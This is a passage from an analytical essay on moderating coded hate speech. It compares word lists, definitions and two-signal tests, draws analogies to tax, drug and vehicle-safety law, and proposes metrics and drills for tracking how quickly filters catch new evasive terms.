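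Narrower questions seem to help. Annotators for *HateModerate* (2023) decided only whether an example matched one line of a policy, and agreed about 90% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates their agreement. For the hateful examples, a score that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.52, probably because nearly all the examples matched, so two people who always answered "yes" would also have agreed. In *Annotating for Hate Speech*, Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) replaced the single question "Is this hate speech?" with a series of smaller ones about newspaper comments in Malta, and agreement was higher in their pilot. These studies used different posts and measures, so we can't use their scores to rank the three forms of rule.

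A broad definition can also catch criticism of policies and ideas. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg had an AI model apply 29 versions of nine platforms' rules to a set of test statements. Snapchat prohibited content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds that include immigration status. Under three versions of that rule, the model removed a statement criticizing immigration policy, which Karg had written as an example of acceptable speech. Karg considers this the model's mistake, but adds that such short rules give it little help in distinguishing criticism of a policy from an attack on people. Because the results come from a model applying the rules, they are not evidence of what Snapchat actually removes.

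### A signal in the post and a signal in its context

Meta removes content as a veiled threat only when it finds one primary and one secondary signal. It first promised to publish its criteria in response to an earlier Oversight Board ruling, described in Meta's *Case on a veiled threat based on religious beliefs*. In *UK Drill Music* (2022), the Board asked Meta to state the two-signal requirement publicly and to specify which signals are primary and which are secondary.

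Meta's current *Violence and incitement* policy requires both a threat signal and a contextual signal for coded statements. A statement gives a threat signal if it is retaliatory, refers to historical or fictional violence, is a threatening call to action, or reveals sensitive information such as where somebody lives. The contextual signal can be local knowledge that violence could be imminent, a report from the target or their representative, or the fact that the target is a child.

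For example, someone might write to a journalist, "Remember what happened to the last reporter here." The reference to past violence is a threat signal, but it is not enough for removal on its own. If the journalist reports the comment, Meta has both signals.

The second signal protects people who mention violence for other reasons. In the *UK Drill Music* case, Meta removed a clip announcing a rap track, and the Board ordered Meta to restore it. A history teacher can likewise refer to a massacre without threatening anyone.

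A rule that requires both signals also misses more real cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 100,000 posts are hateful, and that each signal appears in 80% of the hateful posts and 10% of the others. A rule that looks for one signal catches 240 hateful posts and 9,970 others. If the signals are independent, a rule that requires both catches 192 hateful posts and 997 others. The share of flags that are correct rises from about 2% to 16%, but the rule misses 48 more hateful posts. The signals are unlikely to be independent in journalism about hate, because articles often contain both the coded word and the accusation behind it.

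An evader can prevent one of the signals, a report from the target, by posting a threat where its adult target will never see it. Meta then has to rely on a representative or on local knowledge. Splitting the judgement into two smaller questions should make reviewers more consistent, but assessing "local context" still takes expertise. Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* explains that the company removes such statements only on escalation, when specialists have additional information. Specialists can review a limited number of threats this way, but not every doubtful joke.

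A newer Meta rule resembles this test but omits the check on context. According to internal documents described in The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026), Meta treats a post as a potential violation if it combines the word "antifa" with a "content-level threat signal". Some of these signals are plain, such as a mention of bringing a weapon to an event, but military language and references to historic wars also count. Both the word and the signal are in the post itself, so nobody has to establish that anyone is in danger. The Intercept notes that the rule, applied as written, could restrict a post comparing today's antifascists with those of the Second World War.

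### The word "Zionist"

Meta's rule on "Zionist" also combines a word with a type of attack. The word can mean a supporter of a political movement, whom Meta lets people criticize, or serve as a proxy for Jews or Israelis, whom its rules protect. Meta used to treat it as a proxy only when people compared Zionists to rats or when the context made clear that the word meant Jews or Israelis.

Meta consulted 145 people and organizations about the word "Zionist" and found nothing close to a global consensus on what it means. Its *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to 'Zionist'* (2024) therefore permits the word itself. Unless a post is explicitly about the political movement, Meta removes claims that Zionists run the world or control the media, dehumanizing comparisons, calls for physical harm, denials of existence, and mockery for having a disease. Meta could not settle whether to allow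 statements such as "Zionists are war criminals", so it referred that question to the Oversight Board.

Before Meta's decision, Amnesty International UK's *Zionism/Zionist hate speech policy review must not stifle legitimate criticism* warned against a blanket ban on criticizing Zionists. Meta adopted a much narrower rule, but the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh (2024) and Jewish Voice for Peace objected that even this would probably lead moderators to confuse an ideology with an identity.

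Meta has since rewritten the wider policy. Its current public rule on hateful conduct mentions proxy words without naming any, and it no longer lists denial of a group's existence as an attack, so it is unclear whether that part of the 2024 decision still applies. Users have to work out the rule from an old announcement and a newer policy that do not quite match.

Twitch has a similar clause and explains it with two examples. PC Gamer's *Twitch forbids the use of Zionist to attack or demean* reports that calling someone a "Zionist" followed by the name of an animal breaks the rule, while a complaint about Zionist settlers encroaching on Palestinian land does not. A reader can learn more from one example on each side of a boundary than from a longer definition.

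### Rules and standards

Lawyers discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. A rule might forbid driving faster than 55 miles an hour, while a standard might forbid driving at an excessive speed. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that the main difference is whether officials decide what the law requires before people act, as with a rule, or a court decides afterwards, as with a standard. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time somebody has to apply it or predict how a court will apply it. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often, and standards suit rare and varied ones.

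Suppose researching a coded word for a list takes 200 hours, and each match then saves a reviewer three minutes of interpretation. The entry must match 4,000 posts to save as much time as the research took. Whether it reaches that number depends partly on the evaders. If they drop the word after 1,000 posts, the entry will have saved only 50 hours.

Language models reduce the work of interpretation, which weakens one of the two advantages of a rule in Kaplow's analysis. Meta already uses them for a second opinion on some posts that its older systems have flagged for removal. But the other advantage is predictability, and reducing the work of interpretation doesn't help a user who wants to know in advance whether a post is allowed.

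### Tax schemes and designer drugs

Tax advisers design transactions that satisfy the wording of a tax law while defeating its purpose. Many countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel the tax advantage of an abusive scheme even if no specific provision forbids it. Britain's 2013 rule applies when nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. An independent panel gives an opinion before the tax authority acts. The panel published its first opinion in 2017, finding against a scheme that used gold bullion to reward people who worked for a company.

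Under such a rule, a tax scheme is no longer safe just because it is new, so lawmakers don't have to foresee every variation. Critics object that people should be able to work out their tax before they act, and that the word "abusive" gives officials too much discretion. Others think the British test is so cautious that it stops only the most extreme schemes.

Drug makers can also evade a ban by altering the banned substance slightly and selling the result until the government bans that too. The United States responded in 1986 with a law on these analogues. As most courts read it, a substance meant for human consumption counts as a banned drug if its chemical structure is substantially similar to a banned drug's and it has, or the seller claims it has, a similar effect.

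Prosecutors could then act against a new drug without waiting for a new ban. But chemists disagree about what makes two structures "substantially similar", and in 1992 a federal court in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one stimulant. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew either that the law controlled the substance or what features made it an analogue.

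Britain went further in 2016 and banned the supply of almost anything that affects the mind by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Sellers could no longer get around the law by switching to a new molecule, but the definition was so broad that alcohol, caffeine, nicotine and ordinary food needed explicit exemptions. A Home Office review in 2018 found that open sales in shops had largely ended, but street dealers had taken over some of the trade.

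Platforms could borrow criminal law's concern for fair notice. They can tolerate more vagueness than a criminal court because removing a post is a much smaller penalty than prison, but users can lose their accounts as strikes add up. A platform could therefore remove a post under the broad definition but give a strike only if the user had reason to know what the word meant, for example because of an earlier warning.

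Meta has taken a small step in this direction by letting users erase a first strike for a less severe violation if they complete a short course. *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025), which Meta updated in February 2026, reports that over 80% of those who started the course finished it. This figure doesn't show whether they learned the rule.

### Should platforms publish their lists?

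Twitch keeps its slur list secret so that people can't use it to plan evasions, such as replacing letters with special characters, according to GameDaily's *Twitch’s new harassment policy goes into effect today*. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a Meta representative told the Canadian Parliament that the company doesn't publish its full list of organizations it considers dangerous because people try to game the system and publication might endanger employees. A public list of coded terms would also serve as a glossary for people who want to use them.

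The main argument for publishing a rule is that people can't follow a rule they can't read. The Oversight Board applies a test from human rights law that requires a rule to be clear and accessible enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. Publishing a rule also lets outsiders correct mistakes. Kenyan experts knew that "tugeges" had several meanings, but the case reached them only because one user appealed all the way to the Board.

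Keeping a rule secret probably confuses ordinary users more than it stops committed evaders. Someone who posts coded hate every day can learn by trial and error which words stay up, while someone who loses one comment a year learns almost nothing. This fits the argument from strategic classification that rules leak and that hiding them can increase errors.

A platform can choose a position between publishing its full word list and keeping it secret. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, when the Board asked how Meta compiles its slur lists, the company agreed to publish an overview of the process but not the words. A platform could also show the current list to independent regional experts and publish entries once it has retired them. It could tell each user which word led to a removal, which would give evaders some help, but only one word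 at a time.

### Four posts containing "goyslop"

The table applies the three forms of rule to four invented posts containing "goyslop", a conspiracy theorists' word that many people now use just to mean junk food. The list removes every post that contains a listed word. The definition prohibits spreading the claim that Jews conspire to harm others. The two-signal test removes a post only if it contains the word and there is an accusation against Jews in the post or the surrounding thread.

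| Post | List | Definition by meaning | Two signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that Jewish elites feed people goyslop to weaken them | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| A nutrition video by someone who does not know the word's origin | Remove | Leave up, if the speaker's meaning counts | Leave up |
| A researcher's post that quotes the conspiracy claim to explain it | Remove | Leave up | Remove, unless quotation is exempt |
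| A politician's joke that a school canteen serves goyslop | Remove | Doubtful | Leave up, unless the thread adds an accusation |

The list, the two-signal test and the definition all remove the explicit claim, but if the writer changes "goyslop" to "junk food", only the definition still removes it. YouTube prohibits conspiratorial claims that a protected group is evil or malicious, which fits this post well. Meta's examples of harmful stereotypes mention Jewish control of finance, politics and the media, but not food, so a reviewer has to apply them by analogy. Meta's slur rule also fits poorly, because it covers words that describe or target people, and "goyslop" describes a meal.

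The nutrition video shows why a definition has to specify whose understanding counts. The speaker means only bad food, and most viewers understand it that way, but some will recognize the theory and take the video as support for it. A platform that judges by effect could remove the video because of what those viewers read into it. A platform could instead leave the video up and tell the speaker about the word's origin. If the speaker then adds a hashtag about Jewish influence, ignorance no longer plausibly explains the choice of word.

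Reviewers applying the two-signal test remove the researcher's post because an explanation of the theory naturally includes both signals. An exemption for quotation solves this only if reviewers can recognize the quotation. YouTube requires the educational context to appear in the video itself, not just in the title or description. In the Turkish case, Meta told the Board that merely repeating someone else's slur does not count as raising awareness. A researcher who posts a screenshot without explanation could still have it removed.

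The politician's joke is the hardest case. Meta's exception for satire covers posts that mock the hateful element, and a joke that only uses the word may not do that. The audience's laughter proves little, since some people may laugh at a vulgar word for school food and others at the reference to Jews. Voters also have a reason to know how a candidate talks. The better default is to leave the joke up, let people criticize it, and reconsider if the politician repeats the theory more openly. Under this default, a skilled speaker will sometimes get away with a dog whistle.

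### The parts of a contested specification

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structure for defining disputed concepts. Each specification consists of sentence patterns with slots, definitions of key terms, and criteria or examples for what may fill each slot. One pattern for hateful rhetoric is a text that refers to a target group and expresses hate towards it. "Dehumanization" can fill the second slot without a list of every animal a group might be compared to, so the pattern still applies when the wording changes.

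A structured specification can still be unclear. An expert gave all three of Agarwal and colleagues' specifications for hateful rhetoric 1 out of 5 for clarity, including one that the researchers had converted from published work. They also warn that a vague definition leaves its scope unclear, while an overly detailed one can exclude cases it should cover.

A rule that people are trying to evade needs additional parts. The table gives possible wording for a rule on antisemitic conspiracy claims and distinguishes existing platform practices from proposals.

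| Part | Possible wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The rule prevents people from spreading the claim that Jews conspire to harm others. | Existing practice |
| Whose understanding counts | Judge the post as a well-informed member of its likely audience would. | Proposal, based on the use of regional experts |
| Dated list | Each entry has a hidden meaning, an ordinary meaning, a region and a date. A match prompts a review but does not decide it. | Lists exist; the dates and the limit on their force are proposals |
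| Evidence | Staff sample recent uses before adding a term, and again every six months. | Sampling and audits exist; random samples and the interval are proposals |
| Protected uses | Quotation, condemnation, research, satire and self-reference are allowed. | Existing practice |
| Doubtful cases | Leave the post up without recommending it, and give no strike. | Proposal; Meta's text permits removal |
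| Response time | Review a reported term within three days and decide within two weeks. | Proposal |

When a rule's definition conflicts with its list of examples, the definition has to take priority. Otherwise reviewers will leave up hateful posts that contain no listed word and remove harmless posts that contain one. Meta's guidance on emojis works roughly this way. Its list of examples is not exhaustive, and reviewers are supposed to consider the whole post.

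Dating each word's entry lets the platform change how it treats the word without changing the rule. As "goyslop" spread from extremist forums to ordinary complaints about food, a platform could have downgraded the word's entry and kept its prohibition on conspiracy claims.

Fifty posts containing the term are enough for a first decision if staff choose them at random. If 40 of the 50 are hateful, the true share is probably between about 67% and 89%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a mostly hateful term from a mostly harmless one, but too wide to support a fine threshold. Fifty posts that staff found by searching extremist accounts would be weak evidence of how everyone else uses the term.

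The default for doubtful cases should depend on the harm. A possible threat against a named person may justify temporary removal while a specialist checks it, but a possible insult about food does not. Under the proposed default, some hateful posts will stay up. A platform that limits their reach should tell users, because doing it quietly will add to the suspicions that lead people to disguise innocent words.

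The response deadline should apply both when a term takes on a harmful meaning and when people report that a listed word has become harmless. YouTube has an internal team that watches news, social media and user reports for new trends, which is a sensible way to notice a term early. When a platform retires an entry, it should also restore the posts it removed because of that entry's outdated meaning, without waiting for users to appeal. The figures of three days and two weeks are only starting points, because a platform with staff in a region can move faster than one that first has to find somebody who speaks the language.

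### The pedestrian specification

A specification for pedestrians needs far less of this, because the definition already covers someone in a patterned shirt. The engineers should instead write a separate robustness requirement.

The requirement might state that the detector's miss rate for people in patterned clothing may be at most one percentage point higher than for the same people in plain clothing, across an agreed range of distances, angles and light. When somebody invents a more effective pattern, the engineers add it to the tests and improve the detector if it fails, without changing the definition of a pedestrian.

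## How to test a classifier whose targets respond

Suppose a platform tests its hate speech filter on 2,000 hateful posts picked at random from last year's, and the filter catches 1,800. Its catch rate is 90%, give or take about 1.3 percentage points. That margin holds for future posts only if they resemble the ones in the test.

A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians this year will probably miss about 1% next year, because the people it missed did not learn how to evade it. Clothes and streets change, but engineers can keep up by taking a new sample occasionally.

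People who post hate speech learn from each removal. If a filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each rewrite of a post, someone who tries ten rewrites has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. They can then reuse that version, and other people can copy it. Suppose 40% of hateful posts switch to a wording that the filter catches only 10% of the time. The overall catch rate falls to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%. Testing the filter on 200,000 posts from before the switch instead of 2,000 would make the margin of error ten times smaller, but the estimate would still be 90%.

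### How vehicle standards divide the work

Three documents from ISO, the international standards body, divide up the ways a car's software can go wrong. ISO published the second jointly with SAE, an association of automotive engineers.

| Document | What it covers | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from gaps in a system's specification or limits in its performance | Includes foreseeable misuse, even by other road users; excludes cybersecurity threats and clear violations of the intended use |
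| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity risk, from the first concept to the end of a vehicle's life | Covers attacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Unsafe behaviour caused by AI components, including wrong outputs and hardware errors | Not mentioned in the scope statement |

ISO assigns any "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to the second document rather than the first. ISO/SAE (2021) define an attack as a set of deliberate actions that carries out a threat. This definition doesn't require the attacker to touch the car's electronics, so an adversarial patch on a stop sign seems to fit. *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) also treats stickers on road signs as a security problem. The third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends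 the safety standards to AI components and leaves hazard analysis to those standards.

The distinction between the first two documents depends on intent, which a camera can't detect. A detector that misses a person in a boldly patterned shirt makes the same error whether or not the wearer meant to fool it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* notes that research on such patterns usually counts as cybersecurity, but argues that ISO 21448 should also cover them because malicious signs are part of the environment a car drives through.

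In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) ran a safety analysis and a security analysis on the same camera system. In the security analysis, an attacker puts a sticker on a vehicle and the network detects an empty road. The researchers rated the possible harm as high, and the attack as only moderately feasible because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. In the safety analysis, they gave the worst rating for how well someone could limit the damage from such inputs, because a highly automated car has no driver ready to take over. They conclude that neither analysis is enough alone. The ratings are their own judgements, so the paper shows how to combine the two methods but does not measure the risk.

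Drivers can also fool their own cars. A final draft of ISO 21448, as listed by GlobalSpec, gives the example of a fake hand that makes a car register the driver as holding the wheel. The draft calls this "feature abuse" and excludes it from its scope.

The standards also differ on what should happen after a car goes on sale. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that ISO 21448 assumes engineers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. ISO/SAE instead call for monitoring and incident response, because attackers develop new techniques. Wooderson and colleagues point out that carmakers have limited time to find weaknesses before they approve a new model, while attackers have the vehicle's whole life. According to ISO, the AI document has a clause on periodically re-evaluating the safety argument.

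None of this gives engineers a ready-made test for patches. Slides from the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), describe ISO/SAE 21434's testing requirements as "very high-level". A technical report is meant to add guidance but no binding requirements. Carmakers also can't simply reuse published success rates, because those rates were poor predictors of results on commercial sign recognition.

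### No equivalent for moderation

Moderation has no comparable standards that assign ordinary errors to one process and evasion to another. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Rewording a post to get past a filter is an evasion attack in this taxonomy. The taxonomy provides shared terms but does not require any testing. It also describes attacks on models, so it has no category for a written rule that no longer clearly covers a post.

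The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks their services create, including how deliberate manipulation affects those risks, and pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor could use these duties to ask how quickly a platform detects new coded terms. But the Act does not require platforms to measure this, and a platform that reports one error rate from a fixed sample may reveal nothing about evasion.

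### From fixed tests to moving ones

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses 3,728 short test cases to find which kinds of language a filter misclassifies. It has 18 tests for forms of hate, such as threats and misspelled insults, and 11 for harmless sentences that look similar. For example, it pairs "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants". Google's Perspective API correctly classified 90% of the hateful cases but only 48% of the harmless ones, a gap that a single overall score would have hidden. It correctly classified just 4% of the sentences that negated a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

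*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages. It left out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that resemble slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. Their test cases are also fixed, so they don't measure how well a filter handles new language.

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to write posts that would fool a model, retrained the model on the results, and had the annotators try again. Over four rounds, the annotators produced about 41,000 entries. The share of attempts that fooled the model fell from 54.7% to 27.7%, even though the annotators were getting better at writing deceptive posts. Accuracy on the HateCheck benchmark rose from 60% to 95%, but this was not a fully independent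 check, because in the second round the researchers had told annotators to target weaknesses much like those HateCheck tests.

The models apparently learned to handle the tricks of the twenty annotators they were trained against, but the improvement did not carry over to changes in language. Di Bonaventura and colleagues later ran the models from these rounds on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The first model had an average F1 of 0.598, and the next three had 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592.

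Newer tests include dates, so researchers can compare performance on older and newer language. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which hate speech models lost more than 10% of their F1 score on posts written long before or after their training data. It also lists 19 words, such as "snowflake", that have both innocent and derogatory senses. The list could help a platform check whether a filter distinguishes the two. However, it includes only words with a sense that the online dictionary Wiktionary marks as derogatory or offensive, so it can't include a code that dictionary editors haven't heard of.

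A classifier's score can also fall over time because the test sample has changed. In the Reddit test, GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts dropped from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, probably mostly because hate became rarer in the sample rather than because the model failed to recognise new language. Judging by the scores of a weaker model, which appears to have labelled everything harmless, the hateful share fell from about half to about 30%. F1 usually falls when hate gets rarer, even if the classifier makes the same mistakes at the same rates, because false alarms make up more of what it flags. Calculations from the published scores suggest that GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years. A platform should therefore track the share of hate it catches separately from its false alarms.

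The examples in a dated test still don't change in response to the filter. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed tests can substantially understate how vulnerable moderation models are to users who keep adapting.

### Four measures over time

To measure how well it performs against people who adapt, a platform can record when each coded term appeared, when the filter began to catch it, and what happened in between.

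The catch rate on new terms is

*C* = caught posts with new terms / all known violating posts with new terms,

where a term is new if people first used it with its hidden meaning after the engineers fixed the model. If the filter can search the web, they have to fix what it can look up as well. The platform should calculate *C* for each term, because one popular term can dominate the total. Suppose 200 violating posts use ten new terms. One term accounts for 150 posts, of which the filter catches 135. The other nine account for 50 posts, of which it catches 5. The catch rate is 70% by post, but if those five catches are spread evenly, the average by term is only 18%.

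The detection delay is

*T* = date of first detection − date of first use.

A term should count as detected in the first week when the filter catches at least half of the known violating posts that use it, since a single flag may be luck. Detection times should be summarized over all terms, including those the filter has not yet detected. If the filter took 3, 8 and 20 days to detect three terms and has missed two others for 60 days, the average for the detected terms is about 10 days. The median for all five is 20 days, which is a fairer measure of the filter's speed.

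The reach before detection, *R*, is the number of times people viewed violating posts with the term before the filter began to catch it. If views start at 1,000 in the first week and double every week, the total after *n* weeks is

*R* = 1,000 × (2ⁿ − 1).

The term gets 15,000 views if the platform detects it after four weeks and 31,000 if detection takes five, so the fifth week of delay does more damage than the first four combined. A slow-growing term may do little harm even if nobody detects it for months. The platform should also count later views of old posts, since a filter that catches new posts may leave earlier ones up.

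The wrongful removal rate is

*W* = wrongly removed posts / all removed posts.

The share of removals that are wrong is most useful when measured on the removals that an update added. Suppose a filter removed 1,000 posts a week before an update, 50 of them wrongly, and 1,600 a week after it, 410 of them wrongly. The overall error rate rose from 5% to about 26%. But if the earlier removals stayed the same, the update added 600 removals, of which 360 (60%) were wrong. Staff need to review a random sample of removals to find this out. Appeals are a poor substitute because few people contest the removal of a harmless comment for months, as the Kenyan user did over "tugeges".

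No single measure is enough. A platform could cut *T* and *R* to almost nothing by removing every post with an unfamiliar word, but *W* would then show the harm to innocent users.

### A better score and a worse result

In a hypothetical case, a platform retrains its filter on a year of labelled posts. On a fixed test set of old posts, the catch rate rises from 80% to 90%, with no more false alarms. The engineers report that they have halved the number of missed posts.

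Before the update, the few people who invented new codes often used them beside older ones. The filter flagged some of these posts because of the old codes, and moderators who read the posts learned the new codes too. Once the filter catches the old codes reliably, the inventors stop using them. Their new codes then appear in posts that contain nothing the filter recognizes, and moderators take four weeks to notice them instead of two.

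Ten new codes appear in each quarter. Each draws 1,000 views in its first week, and the number doubles every week.

| | Quarter before the update | Quarter after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on the fixed test set | 80% | 90% |
| Delay before detecting a new code | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Reach of each new code before detection | 3,000 views | 15,000 views |
| Reach of all ten new codes | 30,000 views | 150,000 views |
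| Views of missed posts in familiar wording | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| All views of missed hateful posts | 230,000 | 250,000 |

The update did what the engineers said, halving the views of missed posts in familiar wording, because most people who post hate did not change their habits. But posts using new codes reached five times as many people as before, which outweighed the gain. The fixed test set contained none of the new codes, so it could not show this increase.

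The platform should keep the update and the fixed test set. Old codes such as "1488" stay in use for years, and the test set can show whether a later update has stopped catching them. The platform should also look for a way to replace the source of warning it lost, for example by having moderators read a sample of unflagged posts from accounts that used the old codes.

### What a safety argument can claim

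Car engineers write an argument, backed by evidence, for releasing a system. ISO/SAE call the security version a cybersecurity case, a "structured argument supported by evidence" that the risks are not unreasonable. A platform could write one for its filter, claiming that new evasions will reach a limited number of people and that its staff have practised responding to them. It could not honestly claim that the filter will always catch 90% of hate speech.

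The first claim is that exposure is bounded. If violating posts with a new term can draw at most *v* views a week, and the platform detects and removes them within *T* weeks, they can reach at most *v* × *T* views. With 20,000 views a week and two weeks to respond, the limit is 40,000 views. The platform can reduce *T* by hiring more people who know the communities involved, and reduce *v* by not recommending doubtful posts.

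A real control has to enforce the limit. Requiring a person to review every post that reaches 10,000 views limits the reach of a single post, if the reviewer understands the post, but not the reach of a term that appears in a thousand posts with 500 views each. To limit the term's reach, the platform also has to watch for terms whose use is rising quickly.

The second claim is that the platform has tested its response to new codes. Staff can run drills in which outside experts write posts using codes the moderators have not seen, on a closed copy of the system so that no real user reads them. The experts should keep revising their codes after each removal, because a drill that ends at the first fix tests only whether the platform can catch up once. Staff can compare their response time with the deadline in the written rule.

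Drills produce small samples. If moderators detect the code within two weeks in 10 of 12 drills, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate is about 52% to 98%. A platform that reports "83%" without that range overstates how precisely it knows the rate.

A carmaker can make the same two kinds of claim about adversarial patches. The delay runs from the day someone publishes a new pattern to the day corrected software reaches the cars. Speed limits on automated driving, or a second sensor that the pattern does not affect, can reduce the harm in the meantime. For ordinary pedestrians, a miss rate measured on a representative sample is still good evidence.

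### Measuring what nobody has found

The catch rate on new terms, the detection delay and the reach before detection all depend on someone finding the evasion. A code that fools the filter and every moderator is left out of all three measures, so a platform that stopped looking for new codes would seem to improve. This is a serious objection to these measures, and the replies to it are only partial.

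One test that doesn't rely on the filter is to have people read a random sample of all posts. But coded hate is rare. If one post in 10,000 contains it, a random sample of 10,000 posts will contain none about 37% of the time. Finding none in such a sample is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. On a platform with 100 million posts a day, that would be 30,000 posts a day. The readers also have to know the code or be able to work it out.

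Two teams can also search independently and compare their lists. If the first finds *a* terms, the second finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

*a* × *b* / *m*.

If one team finds 20 terms, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 different terms between them, so about five are probably missing. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The estimate is too low when some terms are hard for both teams to notice, which is likely with the most carefully hidden codes. In the competition at American University, the analysts and the software had no successful terms in common, so the formula gives no finite estimate. The analysts and the software may have been good at finding different kinds of term, but the result is a reason not to treat either list as complete.

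In a drill, the organizers know exactly when each code first appeared and how many posts contained it, so they can measure the delay in detecting a code without searching for its first use. But a code that experts invent for a drill has no community using it, and may be easier or harder to notice than a real one.

Finally, a platform can correct its figures later. When moderators discover a code, they can search old posts for its first hateful use and add up the views it gained before they noticed it. A quarter that seemed to have four new codes may turn out to have had nine. The most recent figures will usually look too good because moderators have had less time to discover the codes. A fair comparison between two quarters gives them the same amount of time for each.
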